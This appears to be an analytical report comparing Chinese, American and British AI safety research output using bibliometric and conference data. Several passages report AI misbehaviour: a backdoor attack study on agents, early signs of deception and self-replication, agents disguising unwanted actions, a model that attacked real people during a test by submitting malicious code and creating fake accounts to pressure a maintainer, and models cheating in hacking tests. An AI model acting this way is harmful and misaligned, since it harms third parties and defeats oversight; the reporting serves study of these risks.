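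The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning*, also part of the Almanac, gives a different result. It covers research on attacks that make machine-learning systems fail and on defences against them. China leads in this field with 8,984 articles, or 27% of the world total, followed by the United States with 6,064 (18%) and India with 3,848 (12%). From 2019 to 2024, Chinese output roughly doubled while American output fell by 9%. China also has a larger share of highly cited articles, 32% against 26% for the United States, although the American articles in that group average more citations (226 against 129).

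China has more articles on adversarial machine learning than on safety as a whole, so at least 2,200 of the adversarial articles must lack the safety label. Some may be safety papers that the classifier missed, since the Observatory's definition of safety research includes defending AI systems against malicious inputs. Others may have nothing to do with safety. For example, the adversarial label might also cover generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two models against each other to produce realistic images.

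The American lead depends considerably on where the Observatory draws this line. If it counted every article on adversarial machine learning as safety research, and none of those articles already had the safety label, the totals would be 17,893 for the United States and 15,756 for China, a lead of 14% instead of 75%. In practice some of them do have the label, so the lead would depend on how many are from each country. If nearly all the American articles but only a third of the Chinese ones already had it, China would lead.

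## Has China passed the United States at the leading conferences?

China passed the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Six leading AI conferences accepted 812 responsible AI papers with authors in China that year and 394 with authors in the United States. In 2024, the United States led by 788 to 322. China's lead is probably real, but such a fast reversal is hard to believe, and part of it may come from the data on authors' affiliations.

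The table includes older 2024 figures from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition gives revised 2024 figures only for the top two countries.

| Country or territory | 2024, first published | 2024, revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| Singapore | 39 | – | 112 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | – | 103 |
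| Hong Kong | 46 | – | 98 |
| Australia | under 32 | – | 84 |
| Germany | 80 | – | 68 |
| Canada | 55 | – | 54 |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

The United States still has the largest total for 2019 to 2025. The figures in the two editions add up to about 3,700 papers for the United States and about 2,000 for China.

### How Stanford HAI finds the papers

Four of the conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) cover AI or machine learning in general. The other two are much smaller and more specialised. AIES covers AI ethics and society, and FAccT covers fairness, accountability and transparency. Staff collect the accepted papers from the conferences' websites and repositories, then search them for four groups of keywords.

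| Topic group | Examples of keywords | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | "adversarial attack", "red teaming", "safety" | 521 | 641 | 23% |
| Fairness and bias | "group fairness", "bias mitigation" | 408 | 462 | 13% |
| Transparency and explainability | "interpretability", "causality" | 355 | 405 | 14% |
| Privacy and data governance | "differential privacy", "machine unlearning" | 186 | 248 | 33% |

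The four groups add up to 1,756 papers in 2025, more than the total of 1,521, because a paper can belong to more than one group. Security and safety has grown the most since 2019, when it had 162 papers.

The keywords for security and safety include "attacks", "cybersecurity" and "fraud detection", but not "alignment" or "robustness", so a paper on alignment counts only if it also uses a listed term, such as "safety". The list better covers research on attacks and defences, a field in which China already leads in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data. This may raise China's count relative to that of the United States, but Stanford HAI used the same keywords for 2024, so the choice of keywords can't explain a reversal in a single year.

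### How unusual is the change?

American authors appeared on 62% of the responsible AI papers in 2024 and 26% in 2025. China's share rose from 25% to 53%. If the United States had kept its 2024 share, it would have had about 940 papers in 2025 instead of 394.

The total number of papers rose by 19%, so a shrinking field doesn't explain why American researchers lost ground. If each paper counts once per country, the number of papers without an American author rose from 490 to 1,127 in a year. If that increase is real, many American research groups must have stopped writing responsible AI papers, or stopped getting them into these conferences, at about the same time.

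Other data don't suggest such a collapse. At the average growth rates in the Observatory's count for 2019 to 2024, the American total would have risen from 788 to about 875 and the Chinese total from 322 to about 440. The Observatory covers far more publications than these six conferences, so the two counts needn't move together, but it would be surprising if one halved while the other grew.

It is also odd that the American count fell by exactly half, from 788 to 394, though this may be a coincidence. Simple double counting of the American papers in 2024 doesn't explain it, because the 2025 edition had already put the American count for that year at 669.

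### Could someone have swapped the labels?

A simpler error would be swapping the two countries' 2025 figures. In that case, the United States would have gone from 788 papers to 812 and China from 322 to 394, which would look quite ordinary.

This can be checked against Stanford HAI's map of total papers for 2019 to 2025, which groups countries into bands, the highest ending at 3,900. The 2025 edition listed 3,158 American papers for 2019 to 2024, and a later revision to the 2024 count raises that to 3,277. Adding 394 papers for 2025 gives 3,671, which is within the highest band, but adding 812 gives 4,089, which is above its limit. The map's data therefore seem to include the lower American figure, unless Stanford HAI reduced its American counts for earlier years while raising the one for 2024.

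The other countries' figures also make a swap less likely. Singapore's count nearly tripled and Hong Kong's more than doubled, while Germany's and Canada's stayed about the same or fell. Researchers in Singapore and Hong Kong often work with colleagues in mainland China, so the three counts are likely to rise together. Stanford HAI's text also calls the reversal "sharp", so its staff had at least noticed that the figures were unusual.

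### Did the method change?

The conferences and keywords are the same in both editions, but Stanford HAI has changed how it checks the papers that match a keyword. It says that people did all of this work for the 2025 edition and that a language model now does part of it.

The paper totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the two editions, so the new check has probably affected only the 2025 papers. It may be somewhat stricter, since the percentage of accepted papers that count as responsible AI fell at five of the six conferences in 2025 and rose only slightly at ICLR. But a stricter check would produce the reversal only if it rejected American papers far more often than Chinese ones. That seems unlikely, because the model is given each paper's title and abstract, not its authors' affiliations.

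The country data are a more likely source of error. Between the two editions, the 2024 count rose by 18% for the United States and 20% for China, although the number of papers stayed the same, so Stanford HAI must have found more affiliations or changed how it credits papers to countries. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the revision, and neither edition describes how these papers were assigned to countries.

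That revision barely changed the ratio of American to Chinese papers, which fell from 2.5 to 2.4. A similar revision to the 2025 figures would give the United States about 460 papers and China about 980. A revision would remove China's lead only if it more than doubled the American count and left the Chinese count unchanged.

A change in the counting rule doesn't explain the reversal either. Stanford HAI seems to have used full counting in both years, and a rule change would have to lower the American count while raising China's. Stanford HAI might have stopped counting a paper twice when it had authors at two universities in the same country, but that would have lowered both countries' counts, and China's rose to two and a half times its previous level.

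Missing affiliations could lower one country's count more than the other's, for example if Stanford HAI failed to collect them from a conference with many American authors. But there is no sign that many were missing in 2025. The top ten countries' shares add up to 119% of all papers, compared with 104% in the first published figures for 2024. If affiliations were missing for 30% of the 2025 papers, the rest would have to average at least 1.7 countries each, which seems too high.

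The errors could also be in the older data. In the 2025 edition, the United States, China and the United Kingdom together have 3,739 papers for 2019 to 2023, or 119% of all responsible AI papers in those years. Their combined share for 2024 is only 79%. International co-authorship is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year, so the first published 2024 figures probably missed many affiliations. The revised figures include some of them, but perhaps not all. If the missing ones were mostly Chinese, China was closer to the United States in 2024 and grew more slowly in 2025 than the figures suggest.

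A reader could answer most of these questions by checking a sample of papers by hand. With 100 randomly chosen papers from each year, they could estimate the American share to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell 62% from 26%. Stanford HAI publishes the data behind its charts, and the papers normally list their authors' institutions.

### Does AAAI explain the reversal?

At AAAI, one of the larger conferences, the share of accepted papers on responsible AI fell from 13.4% in 2024 to 8.0% in 2025. At the other general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the share changed by about one percentage point or less.

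AAAI's decline is too small to explain the American one. The percentage of its papers on responsible AI fell by 40%, so unless it accepted fewer papers overall, the number fell by at most 40%. Charts in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition imply that no single conference supplied more than about 450 of the 2024 papers, so AAAI lost at most about 180. Even if all of those had an American author, they would account for less than half of the American decline of 394. AAAI's decline also doesn't explain China's 490 additional papers.

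The percentage at a single conference has changed sharply before. From 2023 to 2024, it fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. Research interests at two such similar conferences are unlikely to have moved so far in opposite directions in one year. More likely, the method finds a different fraction of the relevant papers each year, which is another reason not to put much weight on any single annual change.

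Stanford HAI hasn't published country counts for each conference. Those counts would help show whether the American decline is real. A real decline would probably appear at every conference, so a drop concentrated at one or two would point to a problem with the data.

### Why China's lead is probably real

Even if the American decline in 2025 were entirely an error and the United States had matched its 2024 count of 788 papers, China would still lead slightly, with 812. Whether China came first therefore depends mostly on whether the count of Chinese papers is roughly right.

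A Chinese share of 53% is roughly in line with research on AI in general. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, measured countries' shares of AI publications in OpenAlex. China's share rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25%. The 2025 data were incomplete when Hung analysed them. Hung used fractional counting, so China's share would be higher than 36% under full counting.

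Hung found that China had recently taken the lead in high-impact AI publications too. This matters for comparing countries at leading conferences, because a country could publish many papers but get few into the most selective venues.

Stanford HAI makes a similar argument, and calls the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications and citations. That lead is a good reason to expect China to rank high, but not to expect it to overtake the United States in one year. China was already well ahead in AI research as a whole in 2024, when its responsible AI count was less than half the American one.

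The timing is more plausible because the Observatory's growth rates for safety research also point to China overtaking the United States in about 2025. However, those rates suggest a gradual change, without the sudden jump in the conference figures.

There are also reasons the American count might really have fallen. Many American researchers have moved from universities to companies, and Hung argues that company research is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. This could also be true of conferences, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their safety work on their own websites. Lower immigration is another possible cause. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year.

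But both of these changes should reduce American output gradually. Fewer arrivals mean fewer new researchers, but those already in the country continue to publish, and the United States still has more AI talent than any other country. The companies were also publishing on their own websites before 2025. Together, the two changes could explain slow growth or a modest decline, but probably not a halving.

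Most likely, China did overtake the United States, but errors in the figures for one or both years made the change look more abrupt than it was. The evidence that China ranked first in 2025 is reasonably good, though the evidence that American output halved is weak.

### Why Hong Kong's separate listing matters

Merging Hong Kong's 98 papers with China's 812 would give a total between 812 and 910, depending on the overlap. That is 2.1 to 2.3 times the American count, so merging them has little effect on the comparison for 2025. It doesn't change the order in 2024 either, since the combined total in the first published figures for that year would be at most 314, against 669 for the United States.

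Counting Hong Kong separately from China makes more difference further down the ranking. Hong Kong has almost as many papers as the United Kingdom. If Stanford HAI merged it with China, Australia would move into the top five.

Listing Hong Kong separately can also mislead readers who compare the responsible AI counts with AI Index figures that include it in China. One example is the Index's country figures for the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, which MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a Japanese bank's newsletter, reproduces with a note that China includes Hong Kong. Leaving Hong Kong out also hides some of the growth in research under Chinese sovereignty, because its count more than doubled in 2025.

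### What would a count of safety papers alone show?

Security and safety papers make up 42% of the responsible AI papers from 2025. Stanford HAI doesn't publish country totals for this group, and one can't work them out from the overall totals, because the other 880 papers could in principle include all 812 of China's.

If each country's share of security and safety papers matched its share of all responsible AI papers, China would have about 340 and the United States about 170. The actual numbers could be quite different. For instance, if Chinese researchers work more on attacks and privacy and American researchers more on fairness, China's lead in security and safety would be larger than its lead in responsible AI overall.

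A count by country would show whether China's lead extends to safety or comes mostly from other topics. It would be more useful if it separated research on attacks from research on how to make models behave as intended. Stanford HAI's present group includes both a paper on detecting fraud and one on testing whether a language model will help someone build a weapon. It also misses some alignment papers because "alignment" isn't one of the keywords. A country could lead this group and still produce little research on the risks of the most advanced models.

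## How much Chinese research addresses the risks of the most advanced models?

Only a small part of Chinese research addresses the risks of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, but that part is growing quickly. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the latest *State of AI Safety in China* report counts 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026. Two years earlier, the monthly average was nearly 15. Concordia AI released the report on 14 July 2026.

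China was producing nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in early 2024, and the number was rising, which suggests about 200 for the year. If Chinese output grew steadily, the Emerging Technology Observatory's data imply about 2,130 Chinese safety articles of all kinds in 2024 and about 110,000 Chinese AI articles. Frontier safety papers would then make up about a tenth of China's safety research and about one in 500 of its AI papers. These fractions are very rough, because the two groups that counted the papers search different sources and use different criteria for what to include.

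### What counts as a Chinese frontier safety paper?

Concordia AI collects preprints and published papers, selecting them mainly by the kind of model they study. Its 2024 report defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models, plus narrower systems that could be dangerous, such as models for bioengineering. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were advanced enough to qualify, but GPT-3 was not. The report excludes low-risk narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

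The report also leaves out autonomous weapons and most work on AI security, such as protecting a model's data or the buildings where developers work. Separating safety from security takes some judgement, because one Chinese word covers both. The report does include research on using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and on attacks that make advanced models misbehave.

Selecting papers by model gives a total larger than the number of papers on severe dangers, because a paper on watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated text) counts as much as one on whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. The threshold for an advanced model also goes out of date. By 2026, GPT-3.5 was far behind the models that most researchers used. Under the 2024 threshold, nearly every safety paper on language models would now qualify, and some of the growth in the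 total would come from researchers moving to newer models rather than from new interest in severe risks.

The test for a Chinese paper, a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", is generous in practice. The notable papers in Concordia AI's 2024 report include one by an international team with a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and work led by a professor at the University of Hong Kong, which the AI Index would not count as Chinese.

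Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works to advance AI safety and governance worldwide, according to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with its founder, Brian Tse. It may therefore have some interest in showing that Chinese researchers take the subject seriously. But it published the full list of papers behind the 2024 report, so anyone who thinks the test too generous can apply a stricter one.

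### How fast is the number of papers growing?

The four published figures are not all of the same kind:

| Period | Papers per month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to about October 2023 | 6 | Average |
| Six months before May 2024 | nearly 15 | Average |
| June 2025 | around 36 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

EconoTimes gives the June 2025 figure as that month's count, but the word "around" suggests the figure could be a rounded average or a reading from a chart.

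A single month is a weak basis for measuring growth. If papers appeared at random, at a constant average of 45 a month, two monthly counts would differ by 21 or more about 3% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 36 to 57. However, researchers often post preprints around conference deadlines, so real monthly counts vary more than random ones, and April and June may not be typical of their years.

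The longer trend is much clearer. Output rose from nearly 15 papers a month to 57 in a little over two years, which is growth of roughly 85% a year. Even if April 2026 was unusually busy and the true average was 45, output tripled. China's broader safety output grew by about 36% a year from 2019 to 2024 in the Observatory's data, so work on advanced models seems to be a growing share of it.

### What do the papers study?

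Concordia AI sorts the papers into research directions based on the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher. The examples in this table are from the 2024 report.

| Direction | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling how AI systems tend to behave and making their actions beneficial | A Fudan University method for getting AI agents to follow social norms |
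| Robustness | Withstanding outside interference | A study of image attacks on Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, by Tsinghua University and the company RealAI |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks, including cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | A set of test questions on the misuse of AI in chemistry, by Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China |
| Evaluations | Detecting dangerous capabilities | Tianjin University's OpenEval, which tests models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", among other things |
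| Interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | A Peking University study of how language models represent beliefs |

A small remaining category includes work on flaws deliberately hidden in models and on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Alignment was the most common subject in 2024. Many alignment papers were about improving training on human feedback, but others studied "unlearning" (removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model) or the alignment of several agents working together. Earlier Chinese evaluations had concentrated on toxic language, bias and forbidden content, while newer ones focused more on power-seeking and help with biological or chemical weapons.

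Few papers studied the interpretability of advanced models. Concordia AI attributes this partly to its own selection rule, because much interpretability research uses smaller models, which are easier to analyze. China may therefore have much more interpretability research than Concordia AI counted.

In one of the robustness papers, researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI studied backdoor attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. A compromised shopping agent might handle most requests properly but always choose one company's product when a customer asks for shoes. The researchers had substantial success attacking both agents that shop online and agents that use software tools. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a flaw, since the testers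 would have to come across the trigger.

The Peking University study of beliefs was more basic research. It found that a simple linear method could read a language model's representation of beliefs from its internal activity. The researchers took this as a sign that language models have some "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe. This is relevant to safety because deceiving people successfully usually depends on knowing what they believe, but the result doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone.

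A larger study, from Shanghai AI Lab, tested about 20 Chinese and Western language models for dangerous capabilities. According to the newsletter Import AI, written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the researchers found that some models had become good enough to pose real risks related to chemical and biological weapons. They also saw early signs of deception and of the ability of models to make working copies of themselves. Models that reason at length before answering were more capable overall but less safe. Clark points out that Western laboratories have reported similar results. At least some Chinese researchers therefore test for the same severe risks as their Western colleagues.

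More recent work has concentrated on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers Chinese papers from 2026 in which agents put finishing a task ahead of safety and disguised actions that went against what people wanted. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes research on self-replication by agents and on making protein-design AI models safer.

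### Who writes them?

Most of the researchers are at universities. The 2026 report identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. The 2024 report listed 11, also mostly at universities and mainly in Beijing and Shanghai.

In 2024, Concordia AI identified the groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, who are usually the senior researchers guiding the work. A group qualified if at least one member was among these authors on three or more frontier safety papers. This requirement was much stricter than the one for the previous list, from October 2023, which had 13 groups. Five of those groups dropped out for lack of recent papers, two at Tsinghua merged because the same professor led the relevant work at both, and four new ones joined.

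If the requirement stayed the same after 2024, the increase from 11 groups to 28 was partly automatic. A group that writes two frontier safety papers a year falls short, but one more paper would put it on the list. The longer list is good evidence that more groups work regularly on the subject, but it doesn't show how many people they employ or how much of their time they spend on safety.

Concordia AI also tried to judge the groups' quality. In 2024, eight of the 11 had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who was on a Stanford list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. These honours can be for work on any subject, so they show that capable researchers had taken up safety, but not that their safety papers were good. Concordia AI calls the measures incomplete and slow to reflect recent work.

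Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one in ten of the papers in the 2026 report. At that rate, it would have co-authored about six of the 57 papers from April 2026. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese organisations that do similar work to government AI safety institutes elsewhere, describes the laboratory as a government-backed institution that mainly supports China's AI industry. Although safety is not its stated focus, the laboratory has built widely used tools for testing models, including SALAD-Bench, a set of questions on dangers such as cyberattacks, malicious software and biological and chemical harm.

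The laboratory also has some influence on the rules for companies. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, one of China's main bodies for AI standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

### Why don't these counts show China's share of the world total?

No one has applied the same rule to other countries. A researcher doing so would need to collect preprints as well as conference papers, use the same threshold for an advanced model, and decide what counts as a "substantial contribution" from American or British authors.

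Dividing the Chinese count by a world total from another source would be misleading. Thirty-six papers a month would be about 430 a year. Using a narrow classification, Silva counted somewhat more than 1,100 safety papers worldwide at ten AI conferences in 2025, which would put China's share at just under 40%. But many of the Chinese papers are preprints that may never have appeared at those conferences, and some are on subjects that Silva might not count, such as deepfake detection. Silva's total also leaves out work that American companies publish only on their own websites. China's true share could be much higher or lower than 40%.

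The growth in the Chinese count doesn't show that China's share is rising either. Silva's worldwide count also rose steeply in 2025, so Chinese output could have doubled in a year while China's share stayed the same or fell. China's apparent lead in responsible AI papers at the 2025 conferences doesn't show a rising share, because most of those papers are on other subjects.

### Do Chinese companies publish safety tests of their models?

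Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for specific models. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked at 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine releases had such a result by the time of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

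Companies may not use published safety research, which is a serious objection to using paper counts to measure how safe Chinese AI is. A university laboratory can publish an excellent test for dangerous capabilities that no company uses before releasing a model. Most of the key research groups are at universities, so they have no direct say in when a company releases a model.

The 3.6% figure probably understates how often companies publish safety results for their most important models. The nine developers averaged about 95 releases each, so the total very likely includes many minor versions. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a safety test only for the largest, its rate is 10%, even though the public has results for the most capable version. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. A figure for only the leading models of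 2026 would better reflect current practice.

Companies may also test models without publishing the results, as China Economic Review notes, and some testing certainly happens this way. CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, evaluates the safety of Chinese companies' models and has invited companies to register for its 2026 tests, according to ChinAI (2026), a newsletter of translations from Chinese. But most of the published results are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which model did badly or whether its developer fixed the problem. Private testing may make a model safer, but the public can't check that it happened.

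Outside researchers can do some of the testing themselves on models that anyone can download, which include many of the leading Chinese ones. Concordia AI runs a platform that independently evaluates advanced models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. Such tests partly make up for what companies don't disclose, but they usually come after release, when copies that people have already downloaded can't be withdrawn.

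Some Chinese companies appear to be paying more attention to safety. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses American and Chinese developers, describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with building some safety research into its products.

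There seems to be no equivalent of the 3.6% figure for American developers, so SemiAnalysis's study can't show how large the gap between the two countries is. The limited comparison available favours the American companies. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that American companies take useful but insufficient steps, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before a release and publishing safety policies. It says that DeepSeek released its v3.2 model without any documented safety testing, and that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy at the time.

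Secrecy is also a problem outside China. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much major developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's (2026) commentary on the latest AI Index. The transparency index covers much more than safety tests, including training data, so it can't replace a count of American models with published safety results. A fair comparison would take the main models that each country's developers released in the same year and count how many had a published safety result on launch day.

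## How large is the United Kingdom's part?

The United Kingdom produces about 4% of the world's AI safety papers and 6% of the highly cited ones. It ranks fourth in the Emerging Technology Observatory's full count for 2019 to 2024, 117 articles behind Germany, and third among highly cited articles. In 2025 it also ranked fourth for responsible AI papers at the six conferences that Stanford HAI covers, with nine fewer than Singapore.

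The United Kingdom's reputation is much larger than that. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, describes the government's AI Security Institute as "widely lauded". In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung calls the institute's first report on AI trends "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far", though she helps run the institute as its chief technology officer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control over AI, provided the United States and China take part.

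Most of this praise is for the government's testing and diplomacy, which paper counts don't measure. Even the diplomatic reputation is open to question. Breese (2026) writes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government presents itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go.

Germany's narrow lead over the United Kingdom is recent. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, the United Kingdom ranked third and Germany fourth. German output has grown slightly faster, but the Observatory also rebuilt its data between the editions, and either could explain the change in rank.

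The comparison with Germany also depends on how selective the count is. For every 100 German papers, there are 95 British ones in the full count, 119 among highly cited articles and 151 at the 2025 conferences. The conference figure is unstable (it was 84 a year earlier), so it is weak evidence that Britain is stronger in the most selective venues.

### Which country gets the credit for Google DeepMind?

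Google DeepMind is the most obvious place to look for missing British papers. It is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Quartz's *What is Google DeepMind* explains that Alphabet created it in 2023 by merging two of its AI divisions, Google Brain and DeepMind, the latter founded in London in 2010. An author who lists only "Google DeepMind" could therefore be on either side of the Atlantic.

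The Observatory locates organisations using the Research Organization Registry (ROR), which has separate entries for Google (United States) and its London subsidiary, *Google (United Kingdom)*. The country credited with a Google paper therefore depends on which entry the Observatory's software selects.

The Emerging Technology Observatory probably counts most of Google DeepMind's papers under its parent, Google, which is listed as an American organisation with 363 safety articles. Google DeepMind has no row of its own among the ten leading companies, the tenth of which, Baidu, has 76 articles. If Google DeepMind were counted separately, it would therefore have no more than 76. That seems unlikely, because the LessWrong classification includes 107 safety papers with a Google DeepMind affiliation from just three conferences, although some of those appeared after 2024.

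The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has a separate dataset on private companies, which it stopped updating in 2026. That dataset credits the work of many subsidiaries to their parent companies, according to its documentation. *Alphabet (including Google)*, an ETO page based on the dataset, lists 9,420 AI articles from 2013 to 2023 under the United States. The Almanac may not follow the same rule when it adds up countries' totals.

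Even the most generous correction has a limited effect. Suppose that every one of Google's 363 safety articles came from London and that none of them already counted as British:

2,471 + 363 = 2,834 articles

If all of Google's articles were added to its total, the United Kingdom would pass Germany's 2,588 and take third place, with well under half of China's total. It would need only 118 of them, about a third, to pass Germany. Among highly cited articles, adding all 119 of Google's would bring the United Kingdom to 432, leaving it third with less than half of China's 916. The real correction must be smaller, since many of Google's researchers work in the United States, and any paper with a co-author at a British university already counts for Britain.

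Under a narrower definition of safety, there are fewer papers to reassign. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined from January 2022 to July 2024. The post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found only 233 papers on all subjects since 2023 in Google DeepMind's own publications index.

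Paper counts are a poor measure of how much AI research takes place in London. DeepMind's accounts for 2024 show that its British company, which had no branches abroad, earned £1,325 million from research and development for the rest of the group. The accounts don't include a separate figure for safety research.

### What does the AI Security Institute publish?

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI models before and after release, studies ways to make them safer, and advises policymakers. It has more than 100 technical staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were 620 full-time-equivalent technical AI safety researchers, and the institute's technical staff equal about a sixth of that number. The comparison is rough, because some of the institute's engineers might not qualify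 as safety researchers and the estimate leaves out much of the university work that the broad counts include.

The Observatory's current figures stop at the end of 2024, so they can include very little of the AI Security Institute's work. The institute's evaluations began only about 14 months earlier, in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025).

Later editions will also miss some of its work, because the Emerging Technology Observatory counts only works in journals, preprint servers or similar venues. The institute publishes in several other forms:

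| Work | Form | Likely to count as an article? |
|---|---|---|
| Study of how AI models persuade people | Paper in *Science* | Yes |
| Investigation of a model's behaviour in a security incident | Preprint | Yes |
| Report on the incident itself | PDF on the institute's website | No |
| Trends in tests of more than 30 advanced AI systems | Report on the institute's website | No |
| Assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking ability | Blog post | No |

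The two items about the incident show how arbitrary the dividing line can be. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. The institute first described the events in a PDF, which an article database would probably miss.

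It then investigated why the model had behaved that way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results. The researchers therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model reasons that nothing is real. The paper is a preprint, so the Observatory can count it.

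The blog posts also contain original results. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. It also worked with CAISI, its American counterpart, on an assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading American models. Another of its studies compared models that anyone can download with the best closed models. Two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

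Including such work would hardly change the United Kingdom's rank. If the institute had issued 100 uncounted reports by the end of 2024, the British total would be 2,571, still just behind Germany's. The omission matters more for judging influence, because the count leaves out a report based on two years of testing but includes a minor workshop paper posted as a preprint.

### Universities and independent groups

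Universities probably write most of the British papers, but no single British organisation can have contributed to more than about 13% of the country's total. The tenth-placed organisation in the Emerging Technology Observatory's ranking has 326 articles, and none of the top ten is British. Oxford was in the top ten for highly cited articles in the ranking's previous edition but has since dropped out.

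Singapore's research is much more concentrated in one institution than Britain's. Nanyang Technological University has authors on 75 of Singapore's 165 highly cited articles (45%), while no British organisation has authors on more than 73 of Britain's 313 (23%). This helps explain why Britain can rank third as a country without having a leading institution.

Some of the best-known British groups have been very small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as having ten technical safety staff and closing in 2024. Its director, Nick Bostrom, wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book that brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. Books like that shape the field but aren't included in counts of recent articles. Apollo Research, an independent group founded in London, tests whether advanced models deceive the people overseeing them. A group like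 this can matter a good deal to developers but add only a few papers to a national total in the thousands.

### How much does British testing depend on American companies?

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute depends heavily on AI developers for access to models that are not yet public. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026).

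A second case followed within weeks. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The account came from unnamed sources who spoke to Politico, and neither company had responded when Kelly asked them to confirm it. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

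Dacombe calls the earlier arrangement a system of patronage that relied on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspect, of the American government. This is a fair objection to any claim that Britain is an independent centre for testing AI. Even with excellent staff, the institute may be unable to examine a dangerous model before release if the developer or its government refuses.

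The second case may have been only a delay, since the reported request was for American authorities to go first. But a delay can defeat the purpose of a pre-release test. If the company launches the model in the meantime, users will already be exposed to any flaw the institute finds.

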